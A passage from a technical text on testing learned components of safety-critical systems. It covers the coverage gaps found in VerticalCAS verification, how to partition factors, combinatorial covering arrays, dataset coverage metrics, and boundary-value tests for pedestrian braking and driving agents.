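Two studies have found unsafe reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer found that if pilots took three seconds to respond, the networks could keep reversing their advice until a near collision became possible. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked VerticalCAS networks by formal verification, which mathematically covers every input in a range instead of a sample. When the intruder flew level, the networks were safe after some previous advisories and unsafe after others, and one of the unsafe cases was a reversal after an instruction to climb. These studies do not show that reversals occur in the cells the DLR team removed, but they give testers good reason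 to test those cells.

Merging the previous advisories creates another gap, because VerticalCAS is a set of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also describes. A data point from one network marks the cell as covered for all nine, so eight could go untested. The DLR team argue that the previous advisory keeps the advice consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter, but it can affect that geometry. In the flight model of *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), the aircraft briefly continues to follow the old advisory after the system issues a new one.

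The intruder's vertical rate matters for a similar reason. An intruder 1,000 feet above with 10 seconds left is well outside the 633-foot limit, but if both aircraft approach each other at the maximum rate, the gap can close by 1,067 feet. The DLR team note that the limit must use the sum of both rates when the intruder can climb or descend. Restricting the ODD to level intruders would be legitimate if the restriction were stated, but the ODD in their table includes intruders that climb and descend. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found dangerous cases even after "do not climb" and "do not descend", which had been safe with a level intruder.

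Even for level intruders, the altitude limit has two smaller weaknesses. It covers only the moment of closest approach, but Julian and Kochenderfer point out that two aircraft may continue in the same direction at the same speed and so need to stay vertically separated afterwards. The limit also excludes an intruder 300 feet away at time zero, even though bad advice a few seconds later could cause a near collision.

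The other weakness comes from binning. Applying each rule to the centre of each cell gives exactly the figure of 76,416. This removes the cell covering 120 to 150 feet and 0 to 1 second, even though an intruder 130 feet away with 0.9 seconds left is inside the limit. Keeping every cell that overlaps the permitted region would add only 1,088 cells.

A more cautious model of encounters with level intruders would keep those cells, drop the diverging rule and test all nine networks. It would have about 1.4 million cells, fewer than the number of rows in the team's existing data. The networks also take little computing time to run. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 5.54 hours of processor time to work out every advisory that each of the nine networks could issue in each of 653,600 cells. For VerticalCAS, the riskiest exclusions therefore saved little work. Excluding cells is more tempting with a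 camera system, because every test needs a photograph or a rendered scene.

### How finely to divide a factor

The most important edges between values are the limits at which the required behaviour changes. Steps of 30 feet put edges at 90 and 120 feet, so the 100-foot limit for a near collision falls inside a range. At the closest approach, the cell from 90 to 120 feet then contains both near collisions and safe passes, however well the network performs. Adding an edge at 100 feet would separate them.

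The same problem can arise with people. An example from Wiesbrock and Großmann divides height at 0.8, 1.65 and 1.8 m. The range from 0.8 to 1.65 m combines toddlers with many adults. The illustrative braking constraint has a lower height limit of 1.0 m, so it would cover some people in that range but not others.

Ranges should be narrow where a small change in the input can alter the outcome, and can be wider elsewhere. Stefani and colleagues call this choosing the width by criticality, although they used equal widths in their demonstration. Julian and Kochenderfer divided altitude into 380 ranges, making them narrowest close to the intruder's altitude, where an error is most dangerous.

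Narrowing the ranges of several factors at once multiplies the number of cells. Halving the width for all four numerical factors in VerticalCAS would produce 16 times as many. It makes sense to refine one factor at a time, starting with the one most likely to have different behaviour within a single range.

Testers can replace some named values with numbers. Stefani and colleagues suggest replacing times of day with levels of illumination, which is an improvement because an evening in June may be brighter than an afternoon in December. Their method does not cover factors whose values have no natural order, such as pedestrian, jogger and cyclist. For these, the tester has to list the values and decide separately whether each one needs subdividing.

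### What mixed results reveal

The statistical form of the uniformity hypothesis also implies when to stop dividing cells. Wiesbrock advises modellers to keep splitting cells until they expect all inputs in a cell to share one failure rate, but admits that they can hardly do so systematically with realistic resources. He therefore recommends making the model as fine as possible. But spreading a fixed number of tests over more cells leaves fewer tests in each, which makes the estimate of each cell's failure rate less certain.

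Test results can show where the model is too coarse. For example, a tester might collect 100 images for one cell of the ten-factor model, all showing a child walking on a dry street in the evening, and find that the detector misses the child in 20 of them. Because some images pass and others fail, no single image could have represented the cell. This does not yet contradict the statistical version of the hypothesis, because each image might have had a 20% chance of failure.

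The tester then sorts the images by distance, which the model leaves out. Half of the children are within 30 m and half are further away, and the detector missed 2 of the near ones and 18 of the far ones. If distance made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The overall 20% miss rate describes neither group, so distance should become a factor. If the failures had instead been concentrated in the darkest evening images, the model would already include the relevant factor, but its value "evening" would be too coarse.

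Two checks guard against a wrong diagnosis. Running the same images again shows whether the system gives different results for identical images, which no new factor would explain. The tester should also confirm the pattern on fresh images that differ only in distance, because anyone who sorts 100 images by enough properties will eventually find a pattern that arose by chance.

A missing property produces mixed results only if it varies between tests. After modelling roads and lanes, Gladisch and colleagues realised that they had left out road friction, and that all their existing tests implicitly assumed normal friction. No pattern in the results could have revealed the omission. Adding four levels of friction raised the number of possible combinations from 1.8 trillion to 7.4 trillion. Testers can guard against such omissions by randomly varying the properties outside the model when they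 produce concrete tests, and recording the values used.

Failures must also be common enough to appear in the tests. If a detector fails in 1% of cases, 20 tests in a cell will all pass about 82% of the time. Wiesbrock describes a more extreme case with hypothetical figures. A system is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. Mixed results would not reveal this difference, because even a million tests would probably contain no failures. Testers will examine it only if someone makes skin colour a factor from the start and requires the limit to hold for each group.

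## Covering combinations of object properties

The ten-factor model of the junction has 9,216 valid cells. At 100 images per cell, a team would have to photograph or render 921,600 images and label them. Combinatorial testing avoids this by covering only combinations of a few values at a time, but the evidence that this is enough comes mainly from ordinary software.

### Coverage and covering arrays

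A *t-way combination* gives values to t of the factors and leaves the others unspecified. "Child, night" is a two-way combination, or pair, and "child, night, icy street" is a three-way combination. A test sets all the factors, so it contains many combinations. With ten factors, each test contains 45 pairs, so a few tests can cover hundreds of them.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define coverage as a fraction. Let U_t be the set of all valid t-way combinations in the model, and D_t the set of those that appear at least once in a collection of tests or images D. The t-way coverage of D is

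CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|

where the bars stand for the number of elements in a set. A *covering array* is a set of tests with a coverage of 1.

When every factor has the same number of values, mathematicians write a covering array as CA(N; t, k, v) (Hiess and Kampel, 2025, *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*). The array is a table with N rows, one per test, and k columns, one per factor, and each entry is one of v values. In any t columns, every possible combination of t values must appear in at least one row. The smallest N for which such a table exists is the covering array number, CAN(t, k, v).

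### An array for four properties

Suppose a tester describes a pedestrian by four properties with two values each, which makes 16 cells. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give an array of five tests that covers every pair for four such factors. With the properties filled in, it looks like this:

| Test | Person | Light | Distance | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
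| 1 | child | dusk | far | partly hidden |
| 2 | adult | day | near | partly hidden |
| 3 | adult | day | far | full |
| 4 | adult | dusk | near | full |
| 5 | child | day | near | full |

There are six ways to choose two of the four factors, and each choice has four combinations of values, so the array must contain 24 pairs. The numbers below show which tests contain each pair.

| Factors | Pairs and the tests that contain them |
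|---|---|
| Person, light | child–dusk 1; child–day 5; adult–dusk 4; adult–day 2, 3 |
| Person, distance | child–far 1; child–near 5; adult–far 3; adult–near 2, 4 |
| Person, view | child–hidden 1; child–full 5; adult–hidden 2; adult–full 3, 4 |
| Light, distance | dusk–far 1; dusk–near 4; day–far 3; day–near 2, 5 |
| Light, view | dusk–hidden 1; dusk–full 4; day–hidden 2; day–full 3, 5 |
| Distance, view | far–hidden 1; far–full 3; near–hidden 2; near–full 4, 5 |

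Four tests would not be enough. For pairs of two-valued factors, there is an exact formula for the largest number of factors that N tests can cover:

k_max(N) = C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Four tests can cover three factors, five can cover four, and six can cover ten, although ten two-valued factors make 1,024 cells.

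The five tests contain only 20 of the 32 three-way combinations. For example, the only child shown at dusk is far away and partly hidden, so no test shows a child at dusk who is close to the car and in full view. The tester also cannot tell which pair caused the failure if the detector misses the child in test 1, because none of that test's six pairs appears in another test. To find out, the tester needs to run more tests that change one property at a time.

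### How a generator builds an array

Most tools build arrays with a greedy method, which makes the best choice at each step and never revises it. IPOG, the method in NIST's tool ACTS, starts with all combinations of the first two factors for pairwise coverage, or the first three for three-way coverage, and then adds one factor at a time.

For the pedestrian, the first two factors give four tests: adult by day, adult at dusk, child by day and child at dusk. IPOG then adds distance, giving each test the value that covers the most new pairs. The first test gets "near", which covers adult–near and day–near. The second gets "far" because that covers two new pairs and "near" would cover only one. The third also gets "far" and the fourth gets "near", which covers the remaining pairs that involve distance.

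Adding the view is harder. The best choices for the four tests cover ten of the twelve new pairs and leave out day–hidden and dusk–full. No single test can contain both, so the method adds two more tests.

| Test | Person | Light | Distance | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | adult | day | near | full |
| B | adult | dusk | far | partly hidden |
| C | child | day | far | full |
| D | child | dusk | near | partly hidden |
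| E | any | day | any | partly hidden |
| F | any | dusk | any | full |

The result has six tests, one more than necessary. But a tester can fill in the entries marked "any" to cover the cases that matter most to the constraint. Choosing "child" and "near" in test F, for example, adds a nearby, fully visible child at dusk, which the five-test array lacks.

PICT, a free tool from Microsoft, is also greedy but finishes one test before starting the next. It starts each test with a combination that no earlier test contains, then gives the other factors the values that cover the most new combinations.

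Proving that an array is as small as possible can take a lot of computation. Hiess and Kampel used almost 512 days of computation to help show that 17 tests cannot cover all three-way combinations of 17 two-valued factors. An array with 18 tests had been known for decades, so the proof settles a mathematical question but doesn't give testers a smaller array.

### Forbidden combinations

The formula for two-valued factors no longer applies when some pairs cannot occur. Finding the smallest array then becomes NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of factors grows. The generator also has to keep forbidden pairs out of every test, including those that would appear only as a side effect of covering other pairs.

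Rules can also combine to forbid pairs that no single rule forbids. For example, if an image taken deep inside a tunnel shows no sky, and an image without sky cannot show the sun, then an image taken deep inside a tunnel cannot show the sun. A tool that doesn't derive such implied restrictions will keep counting the pair as missing or look for a test that cannot exist.

Adding a rule that forbids a pair of values can raise or lower the number of tests needed, or leave it unchanged. In an example from Serra and colleagues, five two-valued factors need at least six tests without any rules. Forbidding one pair leaves the minimum at six, forbidding a second lowers it to five, and forbidding a third raises it to six again. Each forbidden pair is one fewer to cover, but it also limits how the generator can fill in the tests.

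They then compared their own methods with six existing ones, including ACTS 3.2, on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 two-valued factors and up to 80 forbidden pairs. Their fast heuristic sometimes ran out of time, but the arrays it produced never had more tests than those from the existing methods. The heuristic handles only pairs of two-valued factors, so it could not generate tests for the ten-factor model, in which street condition has five values.

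The researchers proved that no valid array exists for 76 of the 300 problems, yet ACTS returned an array for all 76. Each of these arrays must either contain a forbidden pair or leave out a pair that the rules appear to allow. Leaving out a pair is harmless if it really is impossible, but it may also be a sign that someone wrote a rule incorrectly. Testers should therefore use a separate program to check generated arrays against the rules, since checking an array is much easier than generating one.

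### Test counts for the ten-factor model

Gladisch and colleagues used PICT to generate arrays for their model of the junction, with the rule that wet or icy streets always reflect. The rule removes two of the model's 323 pairs.

| t | Valid combinations | Tests | Share of the 9,216 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 | 5.9% |
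| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 | 13% |
| 7 | 84,112 | 2,484 | 27% |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 | 48% |

The pairwise array is at most one test larger than necessary. Four times of day and five street conditions make 20 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them, so any pairwise array needs at least 20 tests.

The team's eight existing scenarios for this junction covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%. Eight tests picked at random from the model would cover about 66% on average, so the existing scenarios were more alike than randomly chosen ones would typically be. When the researchers gave the existing scenarios to PICT as a starting point, it added 15 tests to cover the remaining pairs. That makes 23 tests in total instead of 21, but the team has to produce only 15 new ones.

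The researchers also drew tests at random, 100 times for each sample size, to imitate unplanned data collection. Samples of 21 tests missed about 28.5 pairs and samples of 50 missed about 3.2. Samples of 100 usually covered every pair, though some missed one or two.

The combinations that random tests miss are mostly those of factors with many values. An icy street at night, for example, has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in any one random test, so the chance that 21 tests all miss it is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. Unplanned collection would do worse, because these random tests give every value of a factor the same chance, while ice at night is far rarer on real roads. If it appeared in 1 of every 1,000 images, a team would need about 3,000 independent images for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, so the team would need more of them.

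The much larger model of roads and lanes shows how slowly pairwise arrays grow. It has 1.8 trillion combinations but only 6,604 pairs, which 420 tests cover. When the team added road friction with four levels, a new array still needed only 420 tests. If the team instead kept the old tests, which all assumed normal friction, it needed 63 more. The researchers then repeated the exercise as if friction had varied at random in the old tests. Nine of ten trials needed no new tests and the other needed one, so varying properties outside the model also saves work later.

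### Why a small t might be enough

Small arrays are useful only if most faults can be triggered by a few factors. For ordinary software, the evidence comes from reports of real failures. Wallace and Kuhn (2001) reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo extended this kind of analysis in 2004. Gladisch and colleagues cite the later work for the finding that many errors in spacecraft and medical software came from one factor or two together. According to Hiess and Kampel, most failures involve at most four to six factors, depending on the application.

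A plausible reason is that a programmer's mistake usually affects one branch of the code, and the condition for entering that branch rarely involves more than a few variables. In the bus-fare example, the forgotten rule about peak hours involved two. But these reports include only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needs eight conditions at once rarely causes a failure, so such faults are probably under-represented.

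A neural network has no such branches for individual rules. Many properties of an image can each shift its output slightly and together cause a failure. Suppose a detector gives a clearly visible pedestrian a score of 0.90, and each of five conditions (dusk, rain, a dark coat, a long distance, a parked car in the way) lowers the score by 0.09. The car brakes if the score is at least 0.5. With any four conditions the score is 0.54 and the car brakes, but with all five it is 0.45 and the car does not. The failure needs all five conditions even though none of them increases the effect of another, and even a four-way array may not contain a test that combines them.

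Some failures of learned components depend on few properties. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker involved only one, the choice of figure. But the filtered system missed him in only about 4% of his images, so an array with one image per test would probably have included him several times without a failure. The low-order rule from ordinary software is therefore a hypothesis for learned models, and testers have to check it on each model they test.

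### Measuring the coverage of existing data

The coverage formula applies to any collection of images with recorded properties, even one not planned as a test set. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, by Lanus and Freeman, illustrates this with four animals.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
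| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

The table contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values for three two-valued factors, so its pairwise coverage is 83%. It has no animals with hair and no ocean animals among those that do not give birth to live young. Pairwise coverage gives these two gaps the same weight, although the first concerns a few unusual animals such as the platypus and the second concerns most of the world's fish.

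Gladisch and colleagues measured two public driving datasets in this way. Neither had detailed scene descriptions, so the researchers used the labels that mark the kind of object each pixel belongs to. Each kind became a factor with two values, present or absent. For Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, this gave 34 factors and 2,244 pairs of values, which 13 tests could in principle cover. The training set, with more than 2,000 images, covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the smaller validation set covered 82.9%.

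Most of the gap in the training set came from the labelling. Three labels had the same value in every image: the car carrying the camera, the area outside the region of interest, and licence plates. These accounted for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. Without them, coverage would be about 98%. A more interesting gap is that the validation set contained no tunnels.

The larger dataset, A2D2, has 10,557 images and covered 96.4% of 2,812 pairs. Rain or dirt, speed bumps and the camera car had the most missing pairs. These figures measure how thoroughly the images combine different kinds of object, but not how they vary a pedestrian's age, distance or lighting, so either dataset could reach 100% without including a child at dusk.

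### Comparing training data with deployment data

A model may meet conditions in use that its training data lacked. *Set-difference coverage* measures how many. If T is the data from the place where the system will operate and S is the training data, it is the share of T's combinations that do not appear in S:

SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Suppose the training images show adults by day and at dusk, but children only by day, while the car will encounter adults and children in both kinds of light. One of the four pairs in deployment, children at dusk, is missing from training, so the result is 25%. Swapping the two sets gives 0%, because every pair in the training data also occurs in deployment.

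This asymmetry may explain a puzzling result with satellite images. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe a model that had to decide whether an image contained an aircraft. The model lost accuracy when researchers trained it on 21,151 images from Southern California and applied it to 10,849 from Northern California, but not when they did the reverse. According to Lanus and Freeman, the northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern ones. The northern set, though smaller, was therefore more varied in the ways that the factors captured. That fits the result, but one pair of datasets is not enough to show that the measure predicts such losses in general.

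Cody and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average darkness, and its place on a map divided into 25 regions. A second network, an autoencoder, produced the map by compressing each image into a few numbers, so that similar images lie close together. They then separated the images whose pairs of factor values all occurred in the training data from those with at least one new pair.

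| Rotation | Images with no new pair | Accuracy | Images with a new pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images with a new pair, so sorting images this way does find hard ones. But when the rotation was large, the network also failed on most images without a new pair. An image can contain only pairs the network has seen and still be quite unlike anything in its training data.

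The overall set-difference figure worked less well. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were new to the network stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The reverse figure, the share of training pairs that no longer occurred in the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell. A tester worried about unfamiliar conditions would naturally look at the first figure, which gives little indication of the drop in accuracy.

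The choice of factors also determined the result. In early trials without the map regions, the researchers found no link between coverage and error, because rotating a digit barely changes its darkness and does not open its loop. They present their results as a rebuttal of critics who had found no such link on natural images, but their experiment shows a link only for rotation, a single artificial change, and with a factor they added because it responds to rotation. Two of the four factors also depend on knowing the correct digit, so the method can help to design a labelled test set but could not detect unfamiliar images once a system is in use.

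Researchers can test directly whether a factor matters. Lanus and Freeman describe a procedure that removes one combination from the training data, trains a new model and compares its results on images with and without that combination. The size of the training set and everything else stay the same. For aircraft in satellite images, the image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were right. The season affected only the number found, and the maximum viewing angle affected neither. The procedure gives much better evidence than an expert's guess, but testing every pair in the ten-factor model would mean training 321 models.

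Set differences can also guide the collection of new data. Lanus and Freeman report an earlier study in which adding a few images from the new environment, chosen to fill the gaps in coverage, improved a model more than adding the same number chosen at random.

### Asking for more tests where the risk is higher

Ordinary coverage requires only one image of each combination, which is too few to train a model or estimate a failure rate. A covering array with index λ includes every combination at least λ times, but this minimum is the same for every combination, whether it is adults by day or children at dusk.

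Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let the required number of images vary between combinations. Their measure is *k-projection coverage*, where k has the same role as t elsewhere in this section. Experts give each value of a factor a whole-number weight. The number of images a combination needs is usually the product of its weights, though the definition also allows their sum or maximum.

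Suppose "child" and "dusk" each have a weight of 3, and "adult" and "day" each have a weight of 1. In the last column, images count only up to the required number.

| Pair | Images required | Images available | Images counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, dusk | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Child, day | 3 × 1 = 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Adult, dusk | 1 × 3 = 3 | 40 | 3 |
| Adult, day | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 1,062 | 9 |

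Weighted coverage is 9/16, or 56%, although ordinary pairwise coverage is 100%. Adding a thousand more images of adults by day would not change the weighted figure. With more factors, the calculation sums the counted images and the required images over every choice of k factors, then divides the first total by the second.

Finding the one new scenario that raises coverage most is a hard problem for k = 3, even without forbidden combinations. Cheng and colleagues use standard optimisation software to solve it. They demonstrated this on a system that detects the car in front, using six factors to describe each road scene. Starting from five random images, the software proposed six more scenes, which a driving simulator rendered. Together the eleven scenes covered all 69 possible pairs of factor values. One other pair was excluded as impossible because it placed the car in the second lane of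 a one-lane road.

The demonstration gave every value a weight of 1, so it did not test the weighting, which was the new part of the method. The researchers also did not test whether the extra scenes revealed any failures. Because each weight applies to a single value, a tester who wants more children at dusk must also ask for more children by day or more adults at dusk. Setting the required number for each combination directly would avoid this. Whatever the weights, a set built this way contains far more dangerous situations than ordinary traffic does, so its overall failure rate is not the rate to expect on the road.

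### Choosing t

The constraint is the best place to start when choosing which combinations to test. The example braking constraint sets separate success rates for children and adults in each kind of light. In the ten-factor model, two types of person and four times of day make eight groups. The 21 pairwise tests cover all eight, but average fewer than three tests per group. A group with three tests can include at most three of the five street conditions, so a detector that fails on children at night only when the street is icy could easily pass.

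Testing each group under every other condition requires only the three-way combinations that include both the type of person and the time of day. The simplest way to get them is to merge these two factors into one with eight values ("child at night", "adult at night" and so on) and generate a pairwise array for the resulting nine factors. With eight groups and five street conditions, this takes at least 40 tests, compared with 73 for an array that covers every three-way combination.

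A *variable-strength* array generalizes this idea by using a higher t for some factors than for others. If the testers suspect that pose and contrast also affect whether the detector finds a child at night, they can require every combination of those four factors and only pairs elsewhere. The four factors have 48 combinations, so the array needs at least 48 tests, which can also cover the remaining pairs by varying the other six factors. A full four-way array has 210 tests. Each abstract test needs many concrete ones, so at 100 images per test, the variable-strength array would need about 5,000 images and the full four-way array 21,000.

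Mixed results can mean that a model is too coarse or that t was too low. If a third property explains why some tests with children at night pass and others fail, the testers should raise t for that group of factors.

No practical value of t will catch a failure that needs many mildly difficult conditions at once, like the pedestrian whose score fell below 0.5 only when all five were present. To look for such a failure, the tester can add a test that combines the hardest valid value of every factor. If every factor has two values and no pairs are forbidden, an existing test can be made to do this. Serra and colleagues prove that swapping the two values of a factor throughout an array leaves its coverage unchanged, so the tester can swap values until one row contains all the hard ones. Test 1 in the five-test array, which has a distant, partly hidden child at dusk, is such a row.

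## Testing at and around boundaries

The hardest valid value of a factor is often at the end of its range, such as the shortest pedestrian the constraint covers, the highest speed or the dimmest light. Boundary-value analysis tests values at, just below and just above each limit. In conventional software, this catches incorrect comparisons in the code. A detector has no line of code that compares a pedestrian's height with 1.0 m, so passing these tests proves less than it would in conventional software, but testers still have to show that the constraint holds right up to its limits.

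### Choosing values and counting tests

The *Boundary Value Analysis white paper* (2025) from ISTQB, an organisation that certifies software testers, defines the boundary values of a group as its smallest and largest members. Boundary value analysis therefore works only for factors whose values have an order, such as height.

Lecture slides from the University of South Carolina (2013) list five values to test for a factor with two limits: the minimum, a value just above it, an ordinary value, a value just below the maximum, and the maximum. *Robustness testing* adds one value below the minimum and one above the maximum.

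In the basic scheme, the tester changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at ordinary values. Each factor adds four tests, and one more test has ordinary values throughout, so n factors need 4n + 1 tests. Adding the two out-of-range values raises the count to 6n + 1. Worst-case testing uses every combination of the five values, which takes 5ⁿ tests.

| Scheme | Tests for n factors | 4 factors | 20 factors |
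|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4n + 1 | 17 | 81 |
| Robust | 6n + 1 | 25 | 121 |
| Worst case | 5ⁿ | 625 | about 95 trillion |
| Pairwise over the five values | no simple formula | 25 | 54 |

The basic scheme assumes that one factor at its limit is enough to cause a failure. According to slides from York University, worst-case testing drops this assumption but often produces many tests that find few bugs. The assumption is wrong for a braking car, because a speed that is safe at 40 m may be fatal at 20 m.

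A pairwise covering array is a good compromise. Tyner Blain's blog post *software testing series pairwise testing* (2006) gives a figure of 54 tests for 20 factors, which is lower than the basic count even though the array includes every pair of limits. With only three values per factor (below, at and above one limit), four factors have 81 combinations. Bryce, Lei and colleagues cover all the pairs in a problem of that size, an online shop, with nine tests.

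It is safer to build the array from valid values only and add a separate test for each out-of-range value. If the car switches off its braking function above 50 km/h, for example, a test at 51 km/h can't show how that function responds to a short child in the same test. For four factors, this approach takes 25 array tests and 8 out-of-range tests, or 33 in total.

### Limits in the braking constraint

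The example braking constraint sets numerical limits on height, distance and speed, but describes light only as day, dusk or street lights. The table below replaces those three descriptions with an invented limit of 5 lux.

| Property | Limit | Values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Height, lower limit | 1.00 m | 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 m |
| Height, upper limit | 2.00 m | 1.95, 2.00, 2.05 m |
| Distance when the person enters the path | 30 m | 29, 30, 31 m |
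| Speed of the car | 50 km/h | 49, 50, 51 km/h |
| Illumination at the edge of the ODD | 5 lux | 4, 5, 6 lux |

The step between test values has to be large enough to make a difference in the sensor's output. If the camera shows a 1 m child at 30 m as 33 pixels tall, one centimetre of height is a third of a pixel, so tests at 0.99 m and 1.00 m would be nearly the same. A step of 5 cm changes the child's height in the image by about one and a half pixels.

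The tester also has to decide what should happen just outside each limit. York University's slides suggest that a conventional program should give an error message and recover. That approach works for speed and perhaps for illumination, which the car can measure. A separate constraint could require the car to warn the driver or slow down as it leaves the ODD. The approach does not work for height, because the car should not ignore a child who is 0.95 m tall. A test just below the height limit therefore has no strict pass or fail, but it does show how quickly detection gets worse there.

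### Deriving a limit from braking distance

Some limits come from physics. A car travelling at speed v covers vt metres during the reaction time t, then v²/2a metres while it brakes with deceleration a:

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is 20.7 m. The constraint's 25 m detection limit is based on this distance. In one test, the detector's bounding box first appears at exactly 20.7 m. Eight more tests each slightly raise or lower one of four quantities, which are speed, reaction time, deceleration and the distance at which the box first appears.

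| Quantity changed | Should stop in time | Should hit the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at first detection | 21.2 m (0.5 m to spare) | 20.2 m (0.5 m too far) |
| Speed | 49 km/h (0.7 m to spare) | 51 km/h (0.7 m too far) |
| Reaction time | 0.45 s (0.7 m to spare) | 0.55 s (0.7 m too far) |
| Deceleration | 7.2 m/s² (0.4 m to spare) | 6.8 m/s² (0.4 m too far) |

In a simulator, the tester can feed the car an artificial box at the chosen distance, so these tests check the decision logic and the brakes independently of the detector. Small overruns matter because a car whose stopping distance is 0.7 m too long is still moving at about 11 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

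The derivation also shows that the constraint does not account for the road surface. It requires detection by 25 m, but on a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the car needs 26.2 m to stop. The detector could meet its requirement exactly and the car would still hit the pedestrian. The constraint needs either earlier detection or a lower speed limit for wet roads.

Tests of the detector itself should use distances of 30 m and 25 m. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 5 m between them in 0.36 s, so a detector that processes 10 images per second gets only three or four images. If the software waits for five consecutive detections before it accepts a pedestrian, it will fail this test. If the pedestrian entered the path at 35 m instead, the software would have about seven images and would probably pass.

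Schick (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries*, applied the same idea to one car following another. Suppose that both brake as hard as they can. The safety measure is the distance left between them when they have stopped:

(d + v_L²/2a) − (v_F t + v_F²/2a)

Here d is the initial gap, v_L the speed of the leading car, v_F the speed of the follower and t the follower's reaction time. A negative result means a collision. Schick tested one value on each side of the limit for the gap, the speed difference and the reaction time, giving six test cases. With a reaction time of 0.7 s and a follower 20 km/h faster than the leader, the limit is a gap of 42.56 m. The first two tests use gaps of 42.55 and 42.57 m, and the others change the speed difference by 0.01 km/h or the reaction time by 0.0003 s.

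Such precision is hard to justify. The published figures fit speeds of 100 and 120 km/h and a friction coefficient of 0.90. Changing the coefficient to 0.89 would move the limit by about 22 cm, more than 20 times the step size. Schick also reduced the number of variables by using the difference in speed instead of the two speeds, but the formula still depends on the leading car's speed. At 50 and 70 km/h, the required gap is only 24.1 m, so the six tests cover the limit at only one speed. Schick derived these tests but did not run them on a driving system, so the work provides no evidence of how many failures they find.

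### Three boundaries that need not coincide

All these tests are at limits that somebody wrote down or calculated. A system with a learned component has at least three kinds of boundary:

- the *specification limit*, where the required behaviour changes;
- the *model boundary*, where the component's output changes, for example where the detector stops returning a box;
- the *hazard boundary*, where the whole system begins to enter a hazard.

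Suppose the detector first finds a child at 22 m. It has missed the specification limit of 25 m, but on a dry road the car still stops because the hazard boundary is at 20.7 m. If the detector first finds another child at 25.5 m on the wet road, it meets the specification, but the car hits the child because the hazard boundary has moved to 26.2 m.

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) measured similar differences in CARLA. Seven driving agents had to pass between two parked cars at 12 gap widths, from 3.64 m down to closed. The test car is 1.84 m wide, and the researchers set 2.30 m as the narrowest gap it should attempt, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. For each agent, they estimated the width at which it attempts the gap half the time and the width at which it gets through without contact half the time. The results for six of the agents follow.

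| Agent | Attempts the gap from | Passes without contact from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | every width | 2.90 m |
| SimLingo | every width | 3.38 m |

Tests just above and below 2.30 m would catch SimLingo touching the parked cars, but would not show that it usually touches them in gaps up to a metre wider too. The expert and TFv6 instead do not enter gaps they should take, which is inconvenient but much less dangerous.

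A system sometimes passes a test at the limit but fails easier ones. In another set of scenes, a vending machine and two waste bins stood at the roadside and stuck out into the lane by up to 1.09 m, always leaving enough room for a car to get by. TFv6 did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing was in the lane. It drove past cleanly every time only when the objects stuck out furthest, so testing that hardest valid case alone would have missed the failures.

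The boundaries also depend on which objects form the gap. Of all the agents, SimLingo needed the widest gap between parked cars but the narrowest (2.44 m) between a vending machine and street barriers. A width measured with one set of objects therefore can't be assumed to hold for others.

One run is also not enough to locate a boundary. When Bulat and colleagues repeated a scenario five times with the same traffic settings, they got two different outcomes. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulator's physics diverged. They therefore treated each run as a random draw and gave the boundaries as ranges. For TFv6's attempts, the 95% interval is 2.59 to 3.06 m.

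### Why a learned boundary is irregular

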